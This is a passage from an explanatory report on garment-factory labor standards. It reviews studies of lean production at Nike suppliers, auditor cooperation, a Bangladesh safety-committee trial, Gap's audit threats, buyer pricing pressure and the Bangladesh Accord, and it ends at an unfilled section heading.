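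The change was expensive. Every worker received 25 nine-hour days of training on the job, and workers who had been fully productive under the old system were at first only half as productive. Plant A guaranteed them 81% of their usual production bonus until their productivity recovered. Buyers also helped. According to *Improving Work Conditions in a Global Supply Chain*, a version of the study published in MIT Sloan Management Review, the owners first heard about lean manufacturing at a meeting with a global buyer in 2003. Nike's production staff then advised the plant and implicitly agreed to keep ordering from it during the transition. Without that assurance, a factory might not risk a drop in output.

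The two plants also differed in ways unrelated to lean manufacturing. Plant A had to compete with neighboring factories for skilled sewers, while Plant B was the only garment factory in its area. Most of Plant B's managers did not speak fluent Spanish, and they said they would go back to Asia if labor costs rose. Any of these differences could explain why Plant A treated its workers better.

Comparing Plant A before and after the change helps with this problem, because its owners and location stayed the same. Its average pay was about equal to Plant B's before the change and then rose by about a quarter. Locke and Romis do not give before-and-after figures for working hours, so it is unclear how much overtime fell. Plant A's workers were already making 50% more shirts a day than Plant B's before the change, so lean manufacturing cannot explain the whole gap in productivity.

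Plant B had fewer defects than Plant A, and Nike's local staff considered it technically excellent but weakly committed to labor standards. So the ability to make good shirts on time did not by itself lead to decent hours. Locke and Romis warn that lean manufacturing does not automatically improve conditions, and they give equal weight to Plant A's training and the say it gave its workers.

### What happened when Nike taught lean production

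*Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?*, by Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke, examines the same idea in more than 300 clothing factories in 11 developing countries. Nike opened a training center inside a working factory in Sri Lanka in 2009. Suppliers paid tuition and sent managers there for eight weeks. The managers then set up trial lines in their own factories and added one element of the lean system at a time.

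Nike's staff certified a line as lean once it had eight features. One was that the factory had to connect at least one other process to its sewing line. Most factories moved ironing and packing to the end of the line. Half-finished clothes had previously piled up between these steps. Workers also had to inspect their own output and have a signal, such as a colored flag, to alert the team to problems. The course did not teach labor standards, and Nike did not hold the lean factories to stricter ones.

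About a fifth of the factories had adopted lean production by the start of Nike's 2014 fiscal year. A direct comparison between them and the rest would be misleading, because Nike had invited larger suppliers that it had worked with for a long time and whose leaders seemed committed. The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, the method that Harrison and Scorse applied to Indonesian wages, but with factories that adopted the new system at different times. Their equation is

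grade = η + δ + α × lean + ε

where η is a constant for each factory, δ is a constant for each half-year, and lean is 1 if the factory has any certified lines and 0 if it has none. The first constant removes everything about a factory that does not change, such as its location. The second removes anything that affects all factories at once, such as stricter auditors. The last term, ε, is the variation that remains unexplained, and α is the estimated effect of lean production.

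Adopting lean production raised labor grades by an estimated 0.29 points, counting an A as 4 and a D as 1. It also reduced the chance of a failing grade, a C or a D, by an estimated 15 percentage points. Factories without lean lines failed about 41% of the time, so this is a reduction of more than a third. This second estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a reduction of about 1 to 29 percentage points.

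Several checks support the method's assumption that, without adoption, the adopters' grades would have followed the same trend as everyone else's. The two groups' grades did not diverge significantly in the two years before adoption. Afterward the gap widened steadily, became statistically significant after 18 months and exceeded half a grade after two years. More frequent audits by Nike did not explain the adopters' improvement. When the researchers allowed each country to have its own trend, the estimate fell from 0.29 to 0.21 and was no longer significant at the 5% level, although an alternative measure, the share of a factory's lines that were lean, remained significant.

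Both groups had the same code and Nike's usual audits, so the results are evidence that adding this kind of help to inspection can achieve more than inspection alone. They also show that the help does not need to be about compliance.

### Why did labor grades improve more than safety grades?

Nike graded health, safety and environmental performance in a separate audit, where the estimated improvement was only 0.08 of a grade and not statistically significant. The researchers used this contrast to test two explanations of how lean production affects working conditions.

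The first explanation is that lean production makes a factory depend more on its workers. A manager who has trained people to run several machines and spot defects loses more when they quit, and also needs them to make an effort that a supervisor cannot easily measure. The manager can offer better pay and benefits to keep and motivate them. Distelhorst and McGahan, in *Internal Stakeholders and Socially Irresponsible Employment*, apply similar reasoning to exporters in emerging markets, arguing that manufacturers who compete on quality improve conditions for this reason.

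The other explanation is that lean production gives managers better tools. A factory that controls its inventory is less likely to have boxes blocking the fire exit, and one that tracks its processes can label and store chemicals properly. If this were the main effect, safety grades should have improved most. Both explanations predict less overtime, so data on working hours cannot distinguish between them.

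The researchers favor the first explanation because labor grades improved and safety grades did not. To check what the labor grades measured, they analyzed 442 audits with detailed results for 27 practices. Correct payment of wages predicted a factory's grade best, and a weekly day off, legally required benefits, timekeeping and limits on hours were also among the strongest predictors. But only 50 of the detailed audits covered lean factories, 16 of them from before they adopted lean production. That was too few to estimate the effect on each practice, so the researchers could not directly show that lean production shortened the workweek.

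The result for health and safety is also too uncertain to rule out an improvement. The estimated increase in passing grades was 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 6, so a gain as large as the one in labor grades is well within the margin of error. The difference between labor and safety is clearer on the four-point scale, where it was significant in three of four versions of the analysis. But the safety grade was a coarse measure, since almost no factory received an A and 84% of repeat audits gave the same grade as the one before.

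Fixing some safety violations also requires construction, such as a new exit or new wiring, and changing the production method doesn't provide the money for it. Lean production might therefore have improved housekeeping without raising a factory's grade from a C to a B. The pattern fits the explanation about keeping workers, but better management may also have contributed.

The safety results show why the researchers needed the more complicated method. At the end of the period, lean factories' safety grades were 0.44 higher than other factories', but most of that difference disappears when each factory is compared with its own past. This suggests that Nike had invited factories that were already safer.

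The effects on labor grades varied greatly by country. They were between 0.6 and 0.8 of a grade in India, Malaysia and Thailand, although India had only three lean factories. The researchers found no effect in Sri Lanka, but 85% of the grades there were already passing. They also found none in China, which had almost half the factories and plenty of room for improvement.

The researchers suggest two reasons for the result in China. First, six of the 16 Chinese adopters had converted fewer than a third of their lines, so the change may have been too small to matter. Second, workers in China have few ways to express their views, and the official union opposes giving them more say in decisions. A factory could therefore rearrange its machines without giving workers the responsibility that makes them costly to lose. The researchers did not test either explanation, but the second fits what Locke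 and Romis saw in Mexico.

### Management systems and cooperative auditors

If a factory's internal organization matters, it should help predict which factories fix their violations after an audit. Bird, Short and Toffel (2019) investigated this in *Coupling Labor Codes of Conduct and Supplier Labor Practices*, with data on 3,276 suppliers in 55 countries. According to Harvard's summary of the study, the data came from more than 8,000 audits from 2012 to 2015, all done by one auditing firm against one code.

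Factories improved more between audits if their management systems were certified to an international standard such as ISO 9001, which covers quality, or ISO 14001, which covers environmental management. To be certified, a factory must have documented procedures for finding and correcting its own failures, and these may also help it correct labor violations. Factories with unions also improved more.

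Factories that paid by the piece improved less. A worker who earns more for every extra shirt loses money by stopping to adjust a machine guard, and a supervisor who wants more output has little reason to insist on it. Unlike Plant A, which paid bonuses to teams, Plant B in Mexico paid individual bonuses for output, and its workers avoided learning new tasks because that would slow them down. Bird and colleagues found that management systems and unions offset the disadvantage of piece rates, and that factories with more than one of these structures improved faster.

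These are associations, and a factory that seeks certification may have better managers, who would have fixed its labor violations anyway. Certification also requires good paperwork, and audits rely heavily on documents, so part of the improvement could be in the records rather than in working conditions. The study is therefore more useful to a buyer choosing suppliers than to one deciding whether to pay for their certification.

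Auditors could also provide some of this help. An experienced auditor has seen how hundreds of factories solved the same problem, but she usually just records the violation and leaves. Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016) argue in *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* that factories are most likely to improve when auditors pass this knowledge on. They analyzed thousands of audits in 66 countries and found that suppliers improved more when their buyers took a cooperative approach to monitoring or when their auditors had more training.

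As the researchers expected, auditor training made a bigger difference when the buyer's approach was cooperative. A well-trained auditor has more to teach, but a manager who expects to be punished for admitting problems is unlikely to ask her for advice. Suppliers also improved more in countries where the press and campaign groups put pressure on them, but for those suppliers, better-trained auditors brought no measurable additional benefit. Hugill and colleagues therefore see knowledge transfer and outside pressure as separate routes to compliance.

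Improvement is hard to measure with audits here because their results depend partly on who conducts them. The same researchers found in earlier work that better-trained teams report more violations. If a less-trained team inspects the factory next, it will probably report fewer, and the factory will seem to have improved. A friendly relationship could also make an auditor more lenient, and buyers may choose to cooperate with suppliers they already trust.

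### A randomized trial in Bangladesh

An experiment can avoid many of these problems by randomly choosing which factories receive a program. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, reports one involving 84 factories in Bangladesh with almost 92,000 workers.

After the Rana Plaza collapse, Bangladesh required every factory with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee. Each committee must have six to 12 members, half of them workers, and must meet and assess the factory's risks at least once a quarter. Factory owners resisted the law because they saw the committees as a step toward collective bargaining, and the government did little to enforce it.

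When the trial began, all but one of the factories that completed it had a committee on paper. But a tenth of the committees had never met, and only 15% had ever assessed their factory's risks. This policy-practice decoupling occurred even though any manager could understand the rule.

Boudreau worked with the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a group of 29 multinational retailers and clothing companies that included Walmart, Target and Gap. Its program provided a little help but consisted mostly of supervision. Four members of each committee, two workers and two managers, received two days of training. The committee then wrote a schedule of required activities. For six months, the factory had to send the Alliance evidence of each activity within two or three days of completing it. Factories that repeatedly failed to send it risked suspension, which meant losing the business of all 29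 buyers. The threat was credible because the Alliance suspended 179 factories for various failures during its five and a half years.

Boudreau randomly assigned 41 factories to start the program and 43 to wait. Her team visited each factory before the program, about five months later, and again after nine or ten months. An assessor inspected the production floor with a checklist on the second and third visits, so Boudreau did not have to rely on the Alliance's records.

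| Outcome at the second visit | Effect of the program |
|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | 0.22 standard deviations better |
| Physical safety and awareness | 0.16 standard deviations better |
| Daily visits to the factory clinic | 15–16% fewer |
| Job satisfaction and mental well-being | 0.14 standard deviations worse |
| Wages, employment and labor productivity | No clear effect |

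The improvements in compliance and safety were real but small compared with how much factories typically differ from one another, which is what a standard deviation measures. The most visible change was in risk assessments. By the second visit, 56% of the committees in the program had done at least one, compared with 15% of the others. The result for clinic visits is more tentative, because only 62 factories provided usable records and the effect was significant only at the 10% level. Officially recorded injuries rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. Boudreau suggests workers had become more willing to report minor injuries.

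Even with close supervision, the Alliance's records were sometimes wrong. In 13 of the 36 factories that had started the program by the second visit, the committee had not assessed any risks, although the Alliance's files showed that it had. A few of these factories had counted an assessment that managers did without the committee, and a couple had falsified the record.

### Did the effects depend on management?

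Boudreau had planned in advance to compare factories with better and worse management practices, so she is less likely to have found a difference by searching the data until one appeared. She split the factories at the median of their pre-program management scores. The effects on compliance and safety were much larger in the better-managed factories. The worse-managed factories did not improve, and their workers reported lower job satisfaction.

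Both groups had the same law, training and threat of suspension, so both should have improved if precise wording and strong enforcement were enough. Boudreau concludes that outside enforcement and a factory's internal capacity may be complements, meaning each makes the other more effective. As a hypothetical example, a capable manager who must hold a safety meeting sets aside an hour for it and acts on what workers say. A disorganized one calls the meeting at the last minute, falls behind on an order and makes people stay late, so workers get longer hours and no extra safety.

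This is probably the best evidence available that the same rule can succeed or fail depending on internal capacity, but it has two weaknesses. Boudreau assigned the program at random but could not randomly assign management quality. Better-managed factories differ from others in many ways, and any of these differences could have made the program work. The groups were also small. Each half had about 40 factories, with about 20 of those in the program. Boudreau presents the finding as a direction for further research.

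The trial also cannot show whether better management would have made the other factories comply, because nobody tried to improve their management. Two days of training in how a safety committee works is very different from eight weeks of learning to run a factory. To test this, researchers could teach management in half of the weak factories and then enforce the same rule in all of them.

The trial also cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of pressure, because every factory in the program received both. The pressure may have been essential. Boudreau cites evidence from Gap's suppliers that a failing audit improves compliance when it comes with a threat of fewer orders.

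At the last visit, a few months after the intensive monitoring had ended, the factories in the program still complied better with the law, but their lead in safety was no longer statistically significant. Job satisfaction had recovered and, in the better-managed factories, was significantly higher than in comparable factories outside the program. This suggests that the early decline may have been a temporary effect of the changes, at least where managers could handle them.

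### Who keeps the gains?

Locke took part in both the Mexican and the lean production studies, but he does not regard capacity building as a complete solution. According to a review of his book by the political scientist Layna Mosley, Locke (2013) finds that codes, capacity building and government regulation are each insufficient alone. He argues that workers need a combination of company efforts, long-standing relationships between buyers and suppliers, and government action. The Hewlett-Packard data that Locke analyzed with Distelhorst and others are consistent with this view, since a supplier's country predicted its compliance better than efforts to build its capabilities did.

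Few buyers can do what Nike did, which is one reason for caution. Nike was large enough to run a training center, and its suppliers expected enough future orders to pay tuition and spare their managers for two months. If a brand changes suppliers every season, its suppliers expect to lose its business and have little reason to invest.

Another is that a more productive factory does not have to use its gains to comply. In the invented example, better methods cut the working week from 60 hours to 48. The factory could instead keep its workers at 60 hours and make 22,500 shirts in three weeks. Or the buyer could notice that the factory is faster and ask for the original order in 2.4 weeks, which would also return workers to 60-hour weeks.

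Even the shorter week could hurt workers if their hourly pay stayed the same. In Mexico, the law at the time required double pay for the first nine hours of overtime and triple pay for the next three. A worker on a 60-hour week would therefore earn 48 + (9 × 2) + (3 × 3) = 75 hours' worth of basic pay. On a 48-hour week she would earn 48, a cut of 36%. The factory would save the difference, and its managers would decide whether she got any of it back. The migrants in the Ethical Trading Initiative study who complained about shorter hours had good reason to worry about losing pay.

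At Plant A, the workers seem to have kept almost all of the gain in labor productivity. Output per worker rose by 25% and pay by about 26%, so the labor cost of a shirt hardly changed. The owners benefited from 40% fewer sewing defects and the ability to switch quickly between styles. They also had a strong reason to share the gain, because their newly trained workers could easily have found jobs at neighboring factories. An owner like Plant B's, with no competitors nearby, could have kept more of it.

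The lean production study cannot show how the gains were divided among Nike's suppliers, because the researchers had little information about individual factories or their orders from Nike. The program was partly meant to help suppliers handle smaller orders and faster delivery. The researchers take the results as a sign that such demands need not worsen working conditions if the supplier has the right skills. But they also cite an Oxfam project, which found that suppliers without those skills merely imitated lean production and passed the pressure on to their workers.

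Training can help a supplier meet its buyer's demands, but it does not limit those demands. In the invented example, even the more efficient factory has to run 72-hour weeks if its fabric is a week late and the buyer will not move the delivery date.

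## What changes when buyers tie orders to compliance?

A factory that is able to follow a code may still decide that it isn't worth the money. On a simple view, its owner complies if

C < d × t × V

where C is the cost of complying, d is the chance that the buyer detects a violation, t is the chance that the buyer then leaves, and V is what the factory would lose if that happened. V is less than the sales figure on the order. It is the profit the factory expects from this buyer, minus whatever it could earn by selling the same capacity to someone else. The reasoning resembles the minimum-wage model that Harrison and Scorse used, except that here the penalty is lost business, and the buyer may choose not to impose it.

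In a hypothetical case, complying costs a factory $100,000, the buyer's orders are worth $500,000 to it, and auditors detect 60% of violations. If the buyer drops only 5% of the violators it catches, the expected loss from breaking the rule is 0.6 × 0.05 × $500,000 = $15,000, so the owner saves an expected $85,000 by breaking it. If the buyer drops 40% of them, the expected loss is $120,000 and complying is cheaper. Complying becomes the cheaper choice once the buyer drops more than one in three of the violators it catches.

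| Chance of losing the buyer once caught | Expected loss, 60% detection | Expected loss, 100% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| 40% | $120,000 | $200,000 |

A more exact rule or a better auditor could make detection more likely, but if the buyer hardly ever leaves, the expected loss is only $25,000 even when every violation is detected.

Few owners could put numbers on these chances, and the formula leaves out conscience and bad publicity. Many researchers thought threats would discourage suppliers from admitting problems, so by the 2010s much of the field favored cooperation. Amengual and Distelhorst cite surveys in which only a small minority of buyers used penalties such as ending the relationship. The clothing retailer Gap tried both cooperation and penalties.

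### Gap adds a threat

Amengual and Distelhorst studied pairs of successive audits at 1,366 Gap suppliers in 33 countries between 2010 and 2019. Gap's own staff did most of the audits, which took a day or two and usually happened once a year. Gap's system defined more than 700 kinds of violations. Each factory started with a full score and lost points for violations, and it lost more points for serious and repeated ones. A factory that scored below a fixed cutoff failed.

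Until 2016, when a factory failed, Gap's compliance staff contacted it more often, worked with it on the corrective action plan and explained, for example, how to reorganize production to reduce overtime. Gap seldom ended a relationship over violations, and it dropped failing factories at about the same rate as passing ones.

Pressure on clothing companies had grown since the Rana Plaza collapse, and in mid-2016 new managers at Gap changed how the company dealt with factories that failed audits. The system now automatically notified the sourcing managers, who place the orders, when a factory failed. They told the factory to pass its next audit or risk losing Gap's business. Senior sourcing managers attended meetings with failing factories, and their junior colleagues repeated the warning in quarterly reviews. Under an informal "two strikes" rule, a factory normally got a second chance. Gap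 dropped more than 40% of the factories that failed twice in a row in 2017 and 2018, according to Rotman Insights Hub's *Good intentions don't fix compliance violations — but consequences can*, a summary from the University of Toronto's business school.

Gap rescaled the scores in 2015, but it kept most definitions of violations the same throughout the decade and did not make its rules more precise. The study therefore comes close to testing what happens when a buyer changes the consequences but keeps the wording of its rules.

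### Comparing factories on either side of the cutoff

The study uses regression discontinuity, which assumes that factories just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike. This is plausible because which side such a factory lands on can depend on whether someone left a box in front of an exit that morning or which workers' pay slips the auditor happened to pick.

The method would fail if managers could aim for a bare pass. This was hard at Gap because the scoring formula was complicated and confidential, and a computer in a regional office calculated the result after the auditor had left the factory. If managers had succeeded anyway, scores would have bunched just above the cutoff, but the researchers found no bunching. After 2016, factories on either side of the cutoff were also similar in size, how much they sold to Gap and how long they had worked with it.

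The researchers drew one line through the next scores of factories just below the cutoff and another through those of factories just above it, giving the most weight to the nearest factories. The estimated effect is the distance between the two lines at the cutoff:

effect = predicted next score after barely failing − predicted next score after barely passing

| Period | What failing brought | Effect on next score | 95% interval |
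|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | Help | −1.2 | −4.0 to 1.6 |
| 2015 to mid-2016 | Help | −2.2 | −19.6 to 15.1 |
| Mid-2016 to 2019 | Help and a threat | +11.6 | 2.8 to 20.4 |

From 2010 to 2014, failing an audit made no measurable difference to a factory's next score. The interval around the estimate rules out an improvement of more than 1.6 points, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Once failing put a factory's orders from Gap at risk, it raised the next score by 11.6 points, or 0.8 standard deviations, and made the factory 22 percentage points more likely to pass its next audit.

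The response also depended on what a factory had to lose. Among suppliers that had worked with Gap for at least six years, failing raised the next score by about 26 points. Among newer suppliers the estimate was 4 points, which could easily be chance. Before Gap tied orders to compliance, the length of the relationship had made no difference. *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2025), the published version of the study, also reports that suppliers facing more competition improved more. They are easier to replace, so they have more reason to believe the threat of losing orders.

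The abstract of the published version repeats the increase of 22 percentage points. The estimates in score points come from the 2020 working paper.

### How strong is the evidence?

Every factory got a corrective action plan and technical help, including those that barely passed, and those that failed got more. The study therefore measures what a failing grade and extra help added to Gap's ordinary program. It did not include factories outside that program for comparison, so the result for the earlier period does not mean that cooperation is useless.

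The result also doesn't show that threats work alone, because the help continued after 2016. Help and threats may work only in combination. In the invented case, suppose the buyer's advice cuts the cost of complying from $100,000 to $60,000, and a threat raises the chance of losing the buyer from 5% to 25%, which raises the expected loss from $15,000 to $75,000. With either one alone, complying still costs more than the expected loss, but with both, it costs less. Gap never tried threats without help, so its data can't show how much of the improvement depended on the combination.

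The comparison between periods is weaker than the comparison at the cutoff, since other things may have changed in 2016. Gap's managers told the researchers that the threat was the only major change in the consequences of a rating. Leaving out Bangladesh, where new safety programs had begun after Rana Plaza, did not change the result. Gap was also concentrating its orders on fewer suppliers, but before 2016 even suppliers with large orders had not responded to a failing grade.

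The short period just before the change is the most natural comparison with the later one because Gap used the same scoring system in both. But its estimate is too imprecise to be very informative, with an interval wide enough to include an effect of 11.6 points. The estimates for the two periods differ by about 14 points, with a margin of error of roughly 19. The evidence that failing had no effect under cooperation therefore comes mostly from 2010–2014, when Gap calculated scores differently.

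Gap could also have distorted the result by quickly dropping the least promising of the factories that barely failed. The rest would then have had a higher average score at the next audit even if none had improved. The researchers checked whether barely failing made a factory less likely to have another audit. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, but the interval ran from 20 points lower to 23 points higher. Even a large difference would not explain the whole effect. If scores follow a bell curve, removing the worst fifth of a group raises the average of the rest by about 0.35 standard deviations, less than half the effect the study found.

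Gap re-audited many failing factories after about six months instead of a year, and factories may find it easier to keep up improvements for that shorter time. When these early audits are excluded, the estimates range from 9.7 to 12.9 points, and some narrowly miss significance at the 5% level.

Gap's auditors might also have become more lenient toward factories that their colleagues had threatened. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis using audits by the independent Better Work program, whose inspectors arrive unannounced and generally do not know how Gap turns violations into ratings. In these audits, failing had no clear effect on the next score before the threat but raised it by 29 points afterward. That estimate is based on only 38 audits near the cutoff, with an interval from 5.5 to 53 points. The result is good evidence that leniency at Gap does not fully explain the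 improvement, but the size of the improvement remains uncertain.

Neither set of audits can rule out that factories got better at hiding violations, and the threat of losing orders gives them more reason to do so. Suppose the factory in the invented case can pay $20,000 for a second set of books that cuts the chance of detection from 60% to 10%. When the buyer rarely leaves, the books reduce the expected loss by only $12,500, so they aren't worth buying. At a 40% chance of losing the buyer, they reduce it by $100,000. Hiding the violation then has an expected cost of $40,000, including the books, while ending it costs $100,000. A buyer that strengthens its threats therefore also needs better detection.

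The improvement also stopped well short of full compliance. Failing factories averaged 21.6 violations after the threat began and 16.3 at the next audit, while their most serious violations fell from an average of 0.8 to 0.2. Amengual and Distelhorst suspect that suppliers stop improving once they pass. If so, factories can use a precise pass mark to work out how much they can leave undone.

Other buyers may have less influence than Gap. Gap often bought more than a third of a factory's output, and half of its suppliers had worked with it for over six years. In Bangladesh, according to a study that Amengual and Distelhorst cite, the average relationship between a buyer and a clothing supplier lasted two years. A small brand that frequently changes suppliers has little to threaten them with. And any buyer that carries out a threat to stop ordering from a factory loses its influence there.

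### When the buyer's orders work against its code

Nike found that its own purchasing practices were causing violations of its overtime limits, according to Locke's 2013 book, which Amengual and Distelhorst cite. Such practices raise the factory's cost of complying, as in the example of the late fabric and the fixed delivery date. If one department's late change to an order raises that cost from $100,000 to $130,000, it cancels the effect of another department's threat to stop buying, because even a 40% chance of losing the buyer is an expected loss of only $120,000.

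Lower prices leave the factory with less money for improvements. They also make the buyer's business less valuable, so the factory has less to lose if the buyer cuts its orders.

*Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) documents this kind of pressure in Bangladesh, drawing on a survey of 223 suppliers conducted between March 2016 and March 2017. The average price of a garment had fallen from $5.03 in 2011 to $4.64 in 2016, and the time buyers allowed for making and shipping an order had shrunk from about 93 days to 86. Profit margins had fallen by 13.3%, to an average of 7.7% in 2016. If the value of the orders in the invented case fell by the same 13.3%, the expected loss at a 40% chance of termination would drop from $120,000 to $104,000, barely more than the cost of complying.

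Suppliers have an interest in complaining about prices, and the manufacturers' association helped the researchers get into the factories. But trade records also show that the price of trousers Bangladesh exported to the United States fell by 13% between 2013 and 2017. Cheaper cotton does not explain this, because cotton prices rose by 22% between 2015 and 2017 while the price of the trousers fell by 11%. Anner calculates that exchange rate changes account for less than one percentage point of the decline. He attributes the decline to pressure from buyers, although factories may also have become more efficient or made simpler trousers.

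Anner argues that lower prices and shorter deadlines contributed to low wages, forced overtime and violations of union rights. The timing fits his argument, but his figures are mostly national trends and averages, so they do not show that the factories with the largest price cuts broke the most rules.

In an International Labour Organization survey that Anner cites, 52% of suppliers said they had accepted at least some orders priced below the cost of production. Threatening to withdraw such an order has little force on its own, though a factory may still want to keep the customer to get better orders later.

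### Do compliant factories win more orders?

Gap threatened to take orders away, but a buyer could also reward improvement with more orders. In *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation*, Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin (2019) looked for such rewards at "Active", their name for a North American sportswear and equipment company with a good reputation on labor standards. They matched 1,940 violations at its suppliers with 6,403 purchase orders from 2012 to mid-2015.

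One clothing factory in Asia had 13 open violations in 2012. Active's compliance staff worked with its managers for two years, and by mid-2014 the factory had fixed every violation from the previous audit. That season it received $1.5 million in orders, its smallest total in the period. In October 2014 auditors found 12 violations, including falsified records of working hours. Active placed orders worth $2.3 million over the next three months, mostly for delivery after July 2015, so Active could probably have waited for the factory to improve before ordering. The factory then fixed all but one of the violations, but Active dropped it because of poor quality and late deliveries.

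The pattern was similar across the supply chain. When a factory moved from the half with fewer violations to the half with more, its orders in the following season rose by an estimated $243,000, with an interval from $21,000 to $465,000. That estimate is about 60% of the $394,000 the average factory received each season. Prices and late deliveries did not explain the increase. The relationship was not significant in some versions of the analysis, but no version showed fewer violations leading to more orders. The increase may not have been a reward for violations, since a growing factory might win more orders and also struggle to keep its hours legal.

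Factories with many violations were nonetheless more likely to lose Active's business altogether. Of the 13 factories that Active dropped, 10 were in the half with more violations. One of them had 21 open violations, and its manager had answered a request for disciplinary records with "I will not do this." Active moved much of that factory's work to a more compliant factory in Latin America, even though it charged more. But while the violations were accumulating, Active had increased its orders at the old factory from $468,000 in fall 2012 to $616,000 in fall 2013.

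Amengual and colleagues call this gap between friendly persuasion and termination the "missing middle." They trace it to how Active placed orders. Several departments had to approve each order, usually under time pressure. Most styles came from a single factory, and another might need months to make samples before it could take over. Factories also set minimum order sizes, so a mid-sized company could not easily split its orders. Purchasing staff tended to see compliance as a yes-or-no matter for another team, and key compliance managers did not attend the meetings where orders were allocated.

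Stable relationships help a buyer and supplier cooperate, but they can also make it harder to reward small improvements. At Gap, long relationships made the threat of termination more effective. A buyer can therefore find it easier to threaten to drop a long-term supplier than to move a tenth of its orders.

Distelhorst and Locke (2018), in *Does Compliance Pay?*, found a small reward for compliance in a much larger sample. Their records covered more than 2,000 factories in 36 countries from 2009 to 2012 and came from a sourcing agent, a company that connects retailers with factories. The agent audited the factories and reported their grades to prospective buyers. In 2012, compliant factories received 64% more business than the others, but they were also larger and delivered better goods, more often on time. When the researchers followed the same factories over time, becoming compliant was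 associated with only a 4% increase in annual orders (interval 1% to 7%).

The increase was clearest in clothing, the industry that campaigners had targeted most. This fits the idea that buyers were protecting their reputations, though the study had no direct evidence of their motives. The study also covered only orders placed through one agent, so a factory that gained orders there might have lost them elsewhere.

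How much a factory gains from a 4% increase in orders depends on whether it sells more goods or charges higher prices. At a 2% profit margin, which Distelhorst and Locke use as an illustration, a factory earns $20,000 on $1 million of orders. If it sells 4% more goods at the same price and margin, it earns another $800. If the buyer instead pays 4% more for the same goods, and costs do not change, it earns another $40,000. The researchers had only the total value of each factory's orders, so they could not tell which had happened. An owner would need to know this to judge whether the increase would cover a large bill for new fire exits.

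The results from Active and from the sourcing agent differ, but the two studies measured different things. The agent's factories gained orders when they went from noncompliant to compliant, while much of the change at Active was in how many violations a factory had. Buyers may care whether a supplier passes but care little about how well it does. If so, a factory far below the pass mark has little reason to make partial improvements, and one just above it has little reason to keep improving.

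### Prices in 2025 and 2026

Prices have stayed low. In *Squeezed Dry*, a report for the Swiss campaign group Public Eye, Hachfeld and Eckerlein (2026) analyzed trade in cotton T-shirts, a fairly standard product whose price is easy to follow. European Union importers paid an average of about $16 per kilogram in 2025, and about $13 for shirts from Bangladesh. At a typical weight of around 165 grams, a shirt from Bangladesh cost a little over $2. The average import price rose by only 0.9% a year between 2001 and 2025, so after adjusting for EU inflation, importers paid about 30% less in 2025 than at the start of the century.

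Hachfeld and Eckerlein also drew on nine interviews conducted in 2025 with factory managers, merchandisers and buying agents in Bangladesh. Many described buyers who arrive with a fixed target price, compare it with the cheapest offer from any country and sometimes try to renegotiate after production has begun. Many factories accept orders at or below cost to keep their workers and machines busy, especially in slow months. Trade data suggest that buyers pay more for a while when cotton becomes expensive, but increases in Bangladesh's minimum wage have not led to lasting increases in export prices.

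Some of the large buyers objected that average prices ignore product differences and efficiency gains, though none supplied other figures. The objection has some merit, since a factory that needs less labor for each shirt can charge less without paying its workers less. Nine interviews are also too few to show how common each tactic is. The long fall in real prices is harder to dispute, and makes it unlikely that buyers across the market have been paying more to cover the cost of their codes.

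Hachfeld and Eckerlein propose a minimum price target of about $30 per kilogram, or $5 for a T-shirt, nearly double the 2025 average for EU imports. A higher price would make compliance more affordable and give suppliers more to lose. An owner could still keep the extra money, so the buyer would have to check whether wages and hours improved and be willing to leave if they didn't.

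## Where have precise standards been carried out?

Since 2013, clothing factories in Bangladesh have completed more than 120,000 safety repairs that inspectors have checked, including work on fire exits and columns. The factories made these repairs under the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a contract that brands and unions signed within weeks of the Rana Plaza collapse, and under the agreements that replaced it.

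Brands had been sending social auditors to Bangladeshi factories, including Rana Plaza, for years. Some had also discussed a binding safety agreement. According to Clean Clothes Campaign, Gap contributed to an early text but announced in October 2012, six months before Rana Plaza collapsed, that it would rely on its own monitoring instead. The Accord's first signatories were forty brands, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015, 220 brands had signed, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

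### A contract that bound the buyers

The founding text, the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), required inspectors to apply international or national safety standards and left a chief Safety Inspector to decide which repairs each building needed. Brands had to make their suppliers carry out those repairs on a mandatory schedule. The text contained almost no engineering detail; the exact requirements were in the building standards and in each factory's corrective action plan. This resembles Wijen's idea of combining universal principles with separate versions for local conditions.

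The agreement was much more exact about procedure.

| Step | Who had to act | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| First inspection of every factory | Safety Inspector | Two years, with reasonable efforts |
| Report to the factory, its safety committee, any unions there and the brands | Safety Inspector | Two weeks after the inspection |
| Publication of the report and any repair plan | Safety Inspector | Six weeks |
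| Decision on a dispute between signatories | Steering committee | 21 days |
| Workers' pay while repairs close a factory | Supplier, as a condition of the brand's business | Up to six months |
| Share of the program's costs | Each brand, in proportion to its production in Bangladesh | Up to $500,000 a year |

The Safety Inspector could not also work for a company, union or factory. The steering committee hired the inspector but could not interfere with inspections or the publication of reports unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. Unions and companies had equal numbers of seats on the committee, and the International Labour Organization (ILO) supplied a neutral chair, so the companies could not outvote the other members. A party that disagreed with the committee could go to binding arbitration, and a court in a company's home country could enforce the result. The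 two global unions took two companies to arbitration in 2016, and both cases ended in settlements.

If a supplier refused to take part, the brand had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it. This made refusal riskier for the factory owner. A buyer was more likely to leave when a contract required it, and the factory had more to lose because the other signatories had the same duty and could not replace that buyer. The shared program also spared factories from conflicting brand rules, since one set of inspectors gave each factory one list of repairs.

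The contract was written to bind buyers, but its clauses on money, including prices and orders, were the least precise. Brands had to negotiate terms that made the repairs financially feasible for their main suppliers, and they could also offer loans, invest jointly or pay for repairs directly. The contract included no amounts and no test of what was feasible. Brands also promised to keep their orders from these suppliers at about the same level for two years, but only if the business was commercially viable.

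### How much did the factories repair?

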